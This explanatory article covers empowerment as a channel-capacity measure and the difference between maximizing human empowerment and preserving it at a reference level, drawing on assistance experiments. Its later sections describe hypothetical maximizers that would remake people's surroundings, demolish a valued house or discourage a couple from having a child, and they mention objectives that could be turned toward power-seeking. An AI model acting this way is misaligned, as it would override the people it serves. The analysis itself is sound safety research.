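# Maximizing human empowerment versus holding it at a reference level

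## What is empowerment, and what does it mean to compare it with a reference level?

In research on artificial intelligence, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Computer scientists devised it in the 2000s to give robots and simulated creatures something to pursue when they had no particular task. Some researchers have since proposed applying the measure to people, so that an AI system would estimate how much power a person has over the future and use that estimate to guide its own behaviour.

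A designer could instruct a system to give people as much power over their future as possible, or only to leave them with no less than some reference level, such as the power they had before the system did anything. Suppose a household robot works for someone who can get into four of the six rooms of the house. If it is instructed to maximize, the robot has a reason to open up the other two rooms and then look for anything else that would widen the person's choices. If it is instructed to stay at or above the reference level, it has a reason not to block the four rooms, but no reason to do more. Both instructions require a numerical measure of "power over the future".

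### The measure

The definition of empowerment uses a simple model of an agent (a person, an animal, a robot) acting in a world. A *state*, s, describes the situation at one moment. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do in that state. The current state and action determine either the next state, s′, or the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *time horizon* is how many steps ahead one looks for the effects of actions.

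Take a man standing in a hallway with four doors, and look one step ahead. His action is the door he tries, and the next state is the room he ends up in. Now suppose a friend did not see which door he took but later finds out which room he is in. How much has the friend learned about the action? Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded, gives the answer in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The average amount that one uncertain quantity reveals about another is their *mutual information*. For the action A and the next state S′, starting from state s, it is

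I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

where H, the entropy, is uncertainty in bits. In words: take the uncertainty about where the man will be, and subtract whatever uncertainty would remain if one knew which door he took.

This quantity depends on the man's habits. If he always takes the same door, the friend learns nothing about his choice from the room, because there was nothing to learn. To get at what his actions *could* do, one has to take the habits out, and information theory has a tool for that as well. An engineer who rates a telephone line does not care how much the callers happen to say on it. She wants the most that any way of using the line could get across, which is its *channel capacity*. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's surroundings as a line of this kind, with actions going in at one end and their effects coming out at the other.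 Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here p(a) assigns a probability to each available action, and the maximum is taken over every possible assignment. For a longer horizon, A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the state at the end of it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this form of the formula.

The original version differed slightly in that the channel ended at the agent's own sensor and the formula had no "given s". Klyubin and colleagues wanted to define what an agent does purely by what it perceives. They pointed out that a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, you will never know you have this control. Later authors mostly make the starting state explicit, and many let the channel end in the state of the world.

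If the four doors in the hallway lead with certainty to four different rooms, the man's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors open into the same kitchen, only three outcomes are left and his empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. This is the maximum over all the ways he could choose among the doors, and he reaches it by making the three rooms equally likely. If he chose evenly among the four doors, he would land in the kitchen half the time, and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits. If none of the doors will open, he stays in the hallway whatever he tries, and his empowerment is 0 bits. It is also 0 if each door leads to a random room, with the same odds whichever door he takes, because his choice doesn't affect which room he ends up in, even though the room varies. Partly reliable actions give a value in between. For example, a two-way switch that leaves the lamp in the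 wrong state one time in ten gives 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Because of the logarithm, doubling someone's options adds one bit, whether they go from two options to four or from a thousand to two thousand.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv worked through a slightly larger case in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, another 2005 paper. Their agent was on an infinite square grid and could at each step move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. It could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five, so its empowerment over those horizons was 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. Adding an immovable box blocked some paths and lowered the five-step figure to as little as 5.86 bits near the box. A box the agent could push raised the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because reaching the same cell with the box in a different place counted as a different outcome. When they removed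 the box's position from the agent's sensor, the pushable box made no difference, and the figure was again 5.93 bits everywhere.

An agent's measured empowerment depends on what the designer includes in the description of the world. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a version of the survival game Crafter and measured empowerment only over the contents of the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, an agent's ability to lower its own health would have counted as power. In a physical world, where positions vary continuously, the level of detail in the description also matters. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that heat and sensor noise limit how many outcomes an agent can tell apart, and that an exact calculation may have to state a resolution.

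The formula also doesn't include what anyone wants. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that its eyes can see. This ability adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

Definitions vary in other details. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) lets the person react to events along the way and counts the whole path, not just its end point. The resulting figure is never lower than the original method's and is sometimes higher. A standard algorithm can find the maximum for small problems, but Du and colleagues note that it does not scale to large worlds or long horizons, so applied work has to approximate.

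### What a person could do, what he does, and what merely happens

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues specify that the maximizing probabilities in the formula serve only to score the state and do not model what the human will do. A man with four working doors has 2 bits of empowerment even if he always uses the one to the kitchen.

*Effective empowerment* is the same mutual information calculated under the policy the agent actually follows. It is 0 bits for the man who always goes to the kitchen, and 1 bit if he splits his time evenly between the kitchen and the study. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that empowerment, which that paper and some others call "potential" empowerment, is the greatest effective empowerment achievable from a given starting state. Effective empowerment is therefore at most equal to potential empowerment, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)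 accordingly uses the value under the current policy as a lower-bound estimate. Ji and colleagues, who work with whole policies instead of single actions, describe potential empowerment as a measure of how good a state is, and effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies is from that state.

A sensible agent can have much more potential empowerment than it exercises. *Active Inference* (2026) uses an example from Polani about a footballer with the ball at his feet in front of an open goal. He could send the ball almost anywhere, so his potential empowerment over it is high. But he wants to score, which leaves him only one thing to do, so the empowerment he exercises is small.

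Whether an AI should care about empowerment proper or effective empowerment depends partly on what one hopes to protect. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) builds an assistant on effective empowerment because its aim is to help people reach the states they want, rather than every possible state. This requires knowing how the person behaves. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which applies the idea to people writing text with a language model, acknowledges that an exact calculation would need the person's true policy, which the researchers can't access. Empowerment proper doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require a model of what the person's actions would bring about, which is also hard to get.

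A third notion, *reachability*, concerns one destination at a time: how surely, and how soon, can one get from here to there? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, a room that is certainly two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. If there is only an even chance of arriving in two steps, and otherwise one never arrives, the figure halves to 0.405. With γ set to 1 the delay stops mattering, and reachability is just the best available chance of ever getting there.

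On the empty grid, empowerment was the logarithm of the number of reachable cells because nobody but the agent moved anything and every move worked. Empowerment and reachability can differ when someone else affects the outcome. Suppose the man cannot walk, and a nurse takes him into the garden at four each afternoon regardless of what he says or does. He is certain to reach the garden, but his empowerment over where he will be at four is zero because his actions make no difference. Counting the states he can reach would still include the garden, even though only the nurse brings it about.

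### From a drive for robots to a safeguard for people

Klyubin and colleagues were studying adaptive systems, not human power over AI. They were dissatisfied that designers wrote a new utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) for every system and task. Living things seemed to manage with something more general. A bacterium does well to seek sugar, a chimpanzee to seek status in its group, and a person to seek money, and in each case success increases the number of things they could do next. Players of the board game Othello improved markedly once they had the concept of mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that a single function of this kind might help organisms survive, since evolution's own feedback comes mostly in the form of death. They summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

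In *Empowerment*, a review of the early work on the idea, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even with no bottle to open and without comparing how their lives might go with and without a corkscrew. Salge and colleagues call this preparedness, and empowerment is their attempt to quantify it. On this view, zero empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death, so an agent that seeks empowerment will avoid dying without being separately told to. They admit that the evidence for the biological part of their account is not conclusive. Ji and colleagues used empowerment as a drive for artificial agents in Crafter, and the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night when enemies appeared.

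*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) is the clearest example of the shift towards human empowerment. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Salge and Polani argue that such a robot is hard to build because the wording of the laws is hard to interpret. Lawyers disagree about what counts as "harm", and a robot whose senses and body are nothing like ours has even less basis for deciding. They therefore propose three channel capacities that a robot could calculate. The first runs from the robot's actions to its own sensors and stands in for self-preservation. The second runs from the human's actions to the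 robot's sensors. A robot that raises it stays where the human can affect it and responds predictably, which partly captures obedience. The third, which matters most here, runs from the human's actions to the human's sensors. The robot acts to keep this capacity high, as a counterpart to the law against harm.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes the person's empowerment will stand there. It will also avoid crowding the person, because its body would be in the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position does not affect the person's empowerment.

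Such a robot does not try to make the person use every option. The same paper illustrates this with an empowerment-seeking agent near a cliff. The agent may prefer to stand where it could jump, since jumping is an extra option, but it will not jump if the fall would leave it broken at the bottom. It acts to reach states with high scores, and does not use the probabilities that produced those scores to choose its actions.

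Salge and Polani did not claim to offer a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. They regarded these principles as secondary to the robot's job, and they warned that the time horizon matters. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet, but it could not weigh restrictions that people accept now for the sake of their freedom later, such as environmental laws.

### Two families of objective

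At one point Salge and Polani describe the robot's task as "maximizing, or at least preserving" human empowerment. The difference hardly mattered in their small simulations, but as instructions for an AI system these are different kinds of objective, because only preserving requires a reference level to compare empowerment with.

An *absolute objective* scores a state by how much power people have in it, with no comparison to any other state. In its simplest form it is:

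maximize E(s)

E(s) is now the human's empowerment, and the AI's behavior is part of the channel because whether a person's action has an effect may depend on how the AI responds. A designer can also add the human's empowerment to the reward for an ordinary task. In their experiments on assistance, Du and colleagues multiply the human's empowerment by a weight that the designer sets, then add the result to the task reward.

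A *relative objective* scores a state by comparing people's options in it with their options in a *reference state*, which might be the world as the AI found it or the world as it would have been had the AI done nothing. The form that matters most for what follows is the *shortfall penalty*:

penalize max(E(reference) − E(s), 0)

The "max" means that the penalty is the size of the drop if there has been one, and zero otherwise. This form of penalty comes from research on how to stop an AI from causing needless damage while it carries out a task. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a weighted penalty of this form from the task reward, but they apply it to reachability. They measure how much harder it has become for the AI to reach each state of the world, and average the losses. Replacing reachability with human empowerment changes two things. First, the penalty depends on the person's options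 instead of the AI's. Second, a new option can make up for a lost one because empowerment is a single total, which isn't possible when the loss for each state is counted separately.

Suppose that in the reference state a person can reliably bring about any of four outcomes, so E(reference) is 2 bits. One plan would leave the person with two outcomes, or 1 bit, and another with eight, or 3 bits. Under an absolute objective, the plans score 1 and 3, and doing nothing scores 2. The shortfall penalty is 1 for the first plan and 0 for both the second plan and doing nothing. A stricter relative objective, the *change penalty*, uses the distance |E(reference) − E(s)|. This penalty is 1 for either plan, so the AI is penalized as much for doubling the person's options as for halving them.

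## How can an AI help people by raising their empowerment without knowing their goals?

Most designs for an AI assistant have it work out what a person wants and then help with that. The standard formal model is the *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot share one reward function but only the human knows it, so the robot must estimate it from the human's behaviour. More data will not always fix a bad estimate, because the robot may have a poor model of how people act and mistake a slip for a preference, or the person's goal may not be among the goals the robot considers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites earlier arguments that people's goals change and that nobody can fully identify them.

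Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment would open both B and C without guessing which one the person wants. Opening A or D would not raise the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

An empowerment objective also affects how much of the work the robot does. If heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway, the robot could clear a path or carry the person through. A person who is carried has no empowerment over where they end up, so the objective favours clearing the path.

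### Assistance via Empowerment

In 2020 Du and colleagues built this idea into a robot's reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers whatever doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on the person's estimated empowerment.

In their first test, a simulated person headed straight for a goal cell on a grid, but blocks too heavy for the person to move were in the way. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. In one set of trials two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in another four blocks surrounded the person at the centre. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not arrived within 1,000 steps. The empowerment robot sampled 1,000 possible sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of person and blocks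 that resulted. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| What guided the robot | Person in a corner | Person at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
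| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Direct knowledge of the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the robot was unsure or wrong about the goal and put a block on the goal cell. The person walked up to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither of them did anything further. The empowerment robot would have moved the block because leaving it there took away one of the person's options. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that infers goals but switches to empowerment when it gets stuck.

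The empowerment robot was slower, though the difference in step counts is exaggerated because failed trials are left out. Goal inference's average of 2.27 steps at the centre covers only the half of the trials in which it worked. When it had a short list of candidate goals that included the right one, goal inference never failed and was nearly twice as fast as empowerment at the centre.

Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for a robot that learns alongside a live person, so Du and colleagues devised a faster approximation. From the current state, the computer simulates a handful of random action sequences and uses the variance of their end points as the score. This roughly captures the first term of the mutual information but omits the term that is subtracted from it, so random variation in outcomes would count as empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes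 noise that is small and the same everywhere. On the grid, it still succeeded in 99% of corner trials and 100% of centre trials, taking an average of 8.79 and 6.71 steps respectively.

Du and colleagues then tested the substitute with real people in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which most people find very hard. A software copilot shared the controls and could replace the player's input when it rated that input well below the best available action. It could see the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. They trained two copilots with a reward for landing at the flags, so the training signal depended on the goal even though neither copilot could see it. One copilot also received the variance bonus, with a weight of 0.001. The study therefore measured what empowerment adds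 to a reward for the task.

Twenty people each played 25 practice rounds and then 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). They agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their own control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

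Players' comments suggest that the empowerment copilot helped by slowing and steadying the craft, although nobody had programmed it to do so. It also reduced players' control over left and right, but most could cope with this. When the researchers set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing lowers empowerment.

### Counting another agent's choices

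Du and colleagues' robot needed a simulator to try out possible futures. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They also gave a reason to expect that more options would help someone whose goal is unknown. Agents with very different goals tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues had proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions is to move towards the larger set of possible futures. Extra options are therefore likely to help with an unknown goal, though they may not help with every goal.

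Franzmeyer and colleagues call the agent being helped the leader, and they define its choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader might be in after n steps, given how it behaves.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so likely outcomes count for more than remote ones.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, on the assumption that each action leads to a different state.

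In a world without randomness, entropic choice equals effective empowerment, because each sequence of actions has only one result. When there is randomness, entropic choice is higher, for the same reason that variance is. The researchers also had to hold the helper's own actions fixed in the calculation, because otherwise the helper could have raised the score by moving unpredictably.

Franzmeyer and colleagues began with two small grid puzzles. In the first, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, so the helper only had to stay out of the way. With a short look-ahead and a heavy weight on future choice, it instead blocked the corridor entrance, because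 the leader would have few choices in a dead end. A longer look-ahead fixed this. They also ran Du and colleagues' method on both puzzles with look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 steps and left the corridor free only at 1, so none of the three settings solved both puzzles.

Two larger tests used immediate choice alone. In a foraging game, a leader and a helper had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice became almost as useful as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from pursuers, which caught it less often than when the helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's reward changes only when a pursuer catches it, whereas its immediate choice changes at every step.

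In all these tests, the leader was a program with a fixed policy. In the two larger games, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from that policy, although they intend the method to work from observation. They warn that the objective is not strictly guaranteed to serve the other agent's reward, and that failures like the blocked corridor depend on the settings.

### Learning from the effects of a person's actions

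Random simulations cover less and less of what could happen as a world grows more complicated. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, from 2024, replaces them with a neural network that learns from experience how much the person's actions matter. The objective is effective empowerment, added up over time:

E = expected value of the sum over t of γ^t · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment, with nearer moments more likely. γ is again a discount factor. Because the sum runs over the whole future, an action that increases the person's influence only later can still be worthwhile for the assistant. When the researchers made the assistant consider only the present step, it did far worse.

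To estimate the mutual information, they use *contrastive learning*. The network sees the present situation and a batch of later states, and it has to pick out the one that really followed. It learns to do this once with the person's latest action as a clue and once without it. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

and this is the assistant's reward. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of being in the kitchen a minute from now, and the fact that she has just turned left raises it to 50%. If she does turn up in the kitchen, the assistant earns log₂ 2, or one bit. If her turning left made no difference to where she ended up, it earns nothing.

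The paper also proves a link between this objective and how well the person does:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the person's reward, scaled from 0 to 1 and averaged over all their possible goals. β measures how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. Over a long enough horizon, then, an assistant cannot achieve high effective empowerment while the person's average reward stays low. The proof assumes that every state is reachable, that the person responds sensibly to whatever the assistant does, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. The last assumption is strong, since most people are indifferent to most of the ways the world could be arranged.

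The researchers tested the method on Du and colleagues' grid and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With two blocks on the grid, Du and colleagues' method learned faster than the new one and eventually did equally well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did worse than a robot that moved at random, and the new method did much better than both. In Overcooked, each method assisted a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91.3, against 69.3 for a random assistant, 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the cook's reward and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. The new method also came first in two other layouts, by smaller margins.

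These scores are good evidence against the older method in complicated settings. They are weaker evidence against goal inference, because the version the researchers tested did worse than a random partner in the cramped kitchen and about as well as one in the other two kitchens. No real people took part, and the assistant has to be able to see the person's actions. The researchers also warn that an assistant able to limit its own observations might learn to game the reward.

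### Stopping where the person's decision begins

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types, which millions of people already use. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts out right but later relies on a wrong assumption about what the programmer wants. If she accepts the block, she has to repair it. The paper proposes that the assistant write the predictable part and stop when it reaches a real decision.

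The argument runs through effective empowerment. The unit here is the token, a word or piece of a word. The next token the programmer writes can't carry more information about the rest of the program than there was uncertainty about that token:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

When a programmer's next few words are easy to predict, typing them gives her almost no influence over the program. An assistant that types them for her gets her sooner to a point where her choice makes a difference.

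The researchers create training examples from finished programs, so nobody has to rate suggestions. They cut each program at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each token that follows. They then train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose token probabilities multiply to more than a threshold, and then stop. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and then 0.37. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

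The inequality implies that a predictable token can't matter much, but not that an unpredictable one does. For example, the name of a variable is often hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does. The model that estimates the probabilities also isn't given the problem the programmer is solving, so some of its uncertainty comes only from that missing information.

In most of the tests, a second language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it could accept or reject the assistant's suggestion, then add up to ten tokens of its own. The researchers tested three small assistant models on 554 competitive programming problems. They compared their method with the same models untrained, with untrained models limited to short suggestions, and with models trained to continue for a fixed or random length. With Google's Gemma 3 as the programmer and Llama 3.1 8B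 as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems using the researchers' method and 7.0% using the best alternative.

The advantage varied. When the larger Llama 3.3 70B played the programmer, the same assistant reached 28.2% with the new training and 17.0% with none. Another assistant, Qwen3-8B, reached 21.8% with the new training and 19.8% with the best alternative, a gap about the size of the statistical error. The average improvement of 192% reported in the abstract is close to the relative increase from 9.7% to 28.2%. The 9.7% came from an assistant trained to continue for 20 tokens, which did worse than one with no training.

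Eighteen people then tried the assistant. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the empowerment assistant and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more (p = 0.015). The group accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it, 9.6 per suggestion compared with 12.9. Their ratings of the suggestions' relevance did not differ significantly.

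The empowerment assistant also interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. The study didn't test another assistant that was equally brief, so it can't separate the benefit of stopping at decisions from the benefit of suggesting less text. In the simulations, a continuation needed a total probability of about 80%. For the human study, the researchers lowered this threshold to about 6%, a setting that people in a pilot had tended to prefer, so the assistant that people liked could suggest much less predictable text than the one in the simulations.

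People's preferences are also an uncertain guide to whether an assistant has empowered them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

### How strong is the case against inferring goals?

The best direct evidence that empowerment can beat goal inference still comes from Du and colleagues' grid experiment, where empowerment did better only when the robot's list of possible goals was long or wrong. Franzmeyer and colleagues left the main family of inference methods out of their comparison because those methods need expert demonstrations. The study of coding assistants didn't test an assistant that tried to infer the programmer's intention or asked about it.

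Goal inference has meanwhile improved. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study people who choose their actions partly to show what they want. Two moves may be equally good for the task, so a robot that assumes the person is only being efficient learns nothing from which one they pick. If the person picks the move that better reveals their goal, and the robot expects this, one move can be enough for the robot to identify the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a limited class of assistance games and demonstrate it with a simple block-building task. The simulated person on Du and colleagues' grid stood silently beside the block and could not signal a goal this way.

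*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out that assistants which correct a person's controls without working out the task can improve a single movement but can't plan a sequence of subtasks. Correcting single movements is enough in Lunar Lander. To cook someone dinner, though, a robot would have to plan the subtasks, which requires knowing that the person wants dinner.

### When extra options are worth nothing

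In the grid experiments, almost any cell could turn out to be the goal, so the person might need nearly any option the robot opened up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that maximizing empowerment can fail to help when some options are useless. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot policy lets the person reach any of the goals. Another blocks all four and gives the person seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 possibilities per step, 512 over three steps, and 9 bits of empowerment. Under the helpful policy, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times or reach none, which makes 13 possibilities and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would therefore block the goals and provide the switches.

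Effective empowerment avoids this mistake. A person who cares only about the four goals has no reason to touch the switches, so under that policy their actions carry no information. But it has another problem, which the same paper describes. Suppose a person has two buttons, and each delivers what is on its label 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The buttons carry 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wiring, the buttons still carry 0.9 bits, because the result still reveals which one the person pressed, but the person now never gets what they wanted. Anyone who notices the swap can press the other button. The theorem about average reward in effect assumes that people do notice, but they may not if the system is complicated.

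None of the assistants described here had much opportunity to make either mistake. They could move blocks, hold a door open, fire thrusters, carry ingredients or suggest a few lines of text. Each served one person or one simulated agent, in sessions that lasted minutes or a limited number of steps. In Lunar Lander, the largest test of raising empowerment with real people at the controls, the copilot was also rewarded for landing, which kept it on task. The experiments are good evidence that empowerment can be a useful component under those conditions, but they don't test an assistant that has unrestricted actions and no other objective.

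The researchers themselves are wary of that case. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* warns that someone could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment, which would make it seek power in general. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that reversing the sign of the objective would turn a helper into a tool for weakening political opponents, and that designers have to decide whose empowerment counts, since others may lose out. It also gives an example in which the method works as intended. A couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that maximized their empowerment might try to stop them from having one.

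## Why might an AI that maximizes human empowerment remake the world?

An assistant that discouraged a couple from having a child could be correctly following its objective of maximizing human empowerment. A more capable AI with the same objective could make much larger changes.

An absolute objective gives the present state no extra credit for being the one people live in. Doing nothing is the best plan only if the AI can't reach a state that scores higher. Such states usually exist, since almost any town could have another bridge, better tools or fewer locked doors. An AI that can make these improvements has a reason to do so. It then compares the new state with its alternatives in the same way, and keeps changing things until it can't find any further gain, even if people were content long before that.

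Remaking the world to maximize empowerment may destroy some of what people value. Suppose a woman can bring about 1,024 different outcomes, which is 10 bits, and 24 of them involve the house she grew up in. Demolishing the house and building a workshop on the land would remove those 24 outcomes and add 1,048 others, leaving her with 2,048, or 11 bits. The AI would choose the workshop because its objective depends on how many outcomes she can bring about, not which ones. It would keep the house too if there were room for both.

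The argument assumes that the AI has no other objective, can act widely with little effort, and predicts the results of its actions well. Researchers have tested parts of the argument in simulated worlds.

### Agents that rebuilt their surroundings

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, and earth filled the bottom five layers. The agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. For each possible action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different places where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest count.

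The researchers gave the same program three bodies and let each run for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases. A flying agent had no use for earth, so it dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks. The third agent could neither climb nor fly, and it usually stayed where it was, because digging down would have trapped it and left it with fewer options. A maximizer may therefore leave its world almost untouched when the available changes would irreversibly reduce its options.

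Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each world would give an agent with a different body. The climber and the flyer each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's. For most of the climber's run, its world gave the other two agents less empowerment than it gave the climber, because the climber's objective did not include them.

In another test, a stream of deadly lava divided the world, and the agent typically built a bridge across it within 50 turns. When lava spread over the ground, the agent most often built a small island to stand on. Sometimes it dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. It survived every one of the roughly 50 runs.

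These worlds had fewer than 200 cells, and the agents knew exactly how they worked. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji and colleagues, October 2026) instead used the survival game Crafter, which is far larger. An agent in Crafter sees only part of the world and has to learn the effects of its actions. The method uses two policies. One learns a repertoire of behaviours whose results are easy to tell apart, and the richness of the repertoire available from a given state gives a lower-bound estimate of empowerment there. The other learns to reach states where that estimate is high.

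After a billion steps of training, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements in each run. The best earlier method that also used no rewards from the game reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agents gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table, used it to make tools, and fought or dodged zombies and skeletons. Early in training, they walled themselves in with plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. The achievement counts come from five separately trained agents, each tested in 128 worlds, but the evidence for the shelters comes from selected episodes.

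### From an agent's own power to a person's

The agents in both studies maximized their own empowerment, so the claim that an AI would rebuild the world to raise human empowerment is an inference from those studies.

Much of the reasoning about an agent that maximizes its own empowerment also applies to one that maximizes a person's, because the change of goal gives the agent no special reason to keep the world as it is. Building for someone else can also be much like building for oneself, since, as Salge and colleagues point out, a second agent with a similar body could use the climber's staircase and would gain empowerment immediately.

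To benefit from changes to her world, a person has to understand them. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If it knows where it is, it has 2 bits of empowerment. If it doesn't know, it can't predict where any move will take it, and its empowerment is zero. Similarly, someone whose city changed overnight would lose much of her power until she learned her way around. But the usual formula, E(s), assumes the current state is known, so it would leave out her confusion. A designer could instead use a measure that reflects what the person knows, which would give the AI a reason to change the city slowly, or to put up signs and keep changing it.

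An AI acting for a person is also more likely to make large changes than the agents in the block world, because it could use machines, money and other people's labour. Those agents could alter only what their own bodies could reach, one block at a time. The experiments therefore support the claim that a maximizer will alter its surroundings when that creates options, but they don't show how far an AI would go on a person's behalf.

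### Which variables count

A maximizer's behaviour also depends on which parts of the world the designer includes in the score. Salge and colleagues counted only the agent's location, so their agents treated earth only as something to climb on or remove.

Ji and colleagues changed which variables they counted while keeping the body and the surroundings the same. They put a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in a walled arena with a ball. When they counted all 42 variables, including the angles of the ant's joints and the positions of the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When they counted only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball.

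A designer who wants to empower a person has to decide whether health counts as an outcome. Ji and colleagues left it out in Crafter, where they counted only the inventory. If health counts, giving the person a reliable way to make herself ill raises her score. If it doesn't, the AI has a reason to protect her health only when illness would reduce her control over something that does count. The agents in Crafter avoided death because a dead agent can't change its inventory, but that incentive would not protect a person from a painful illness that left her in full control of whatever the designer had counted.

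### Control that is worth little

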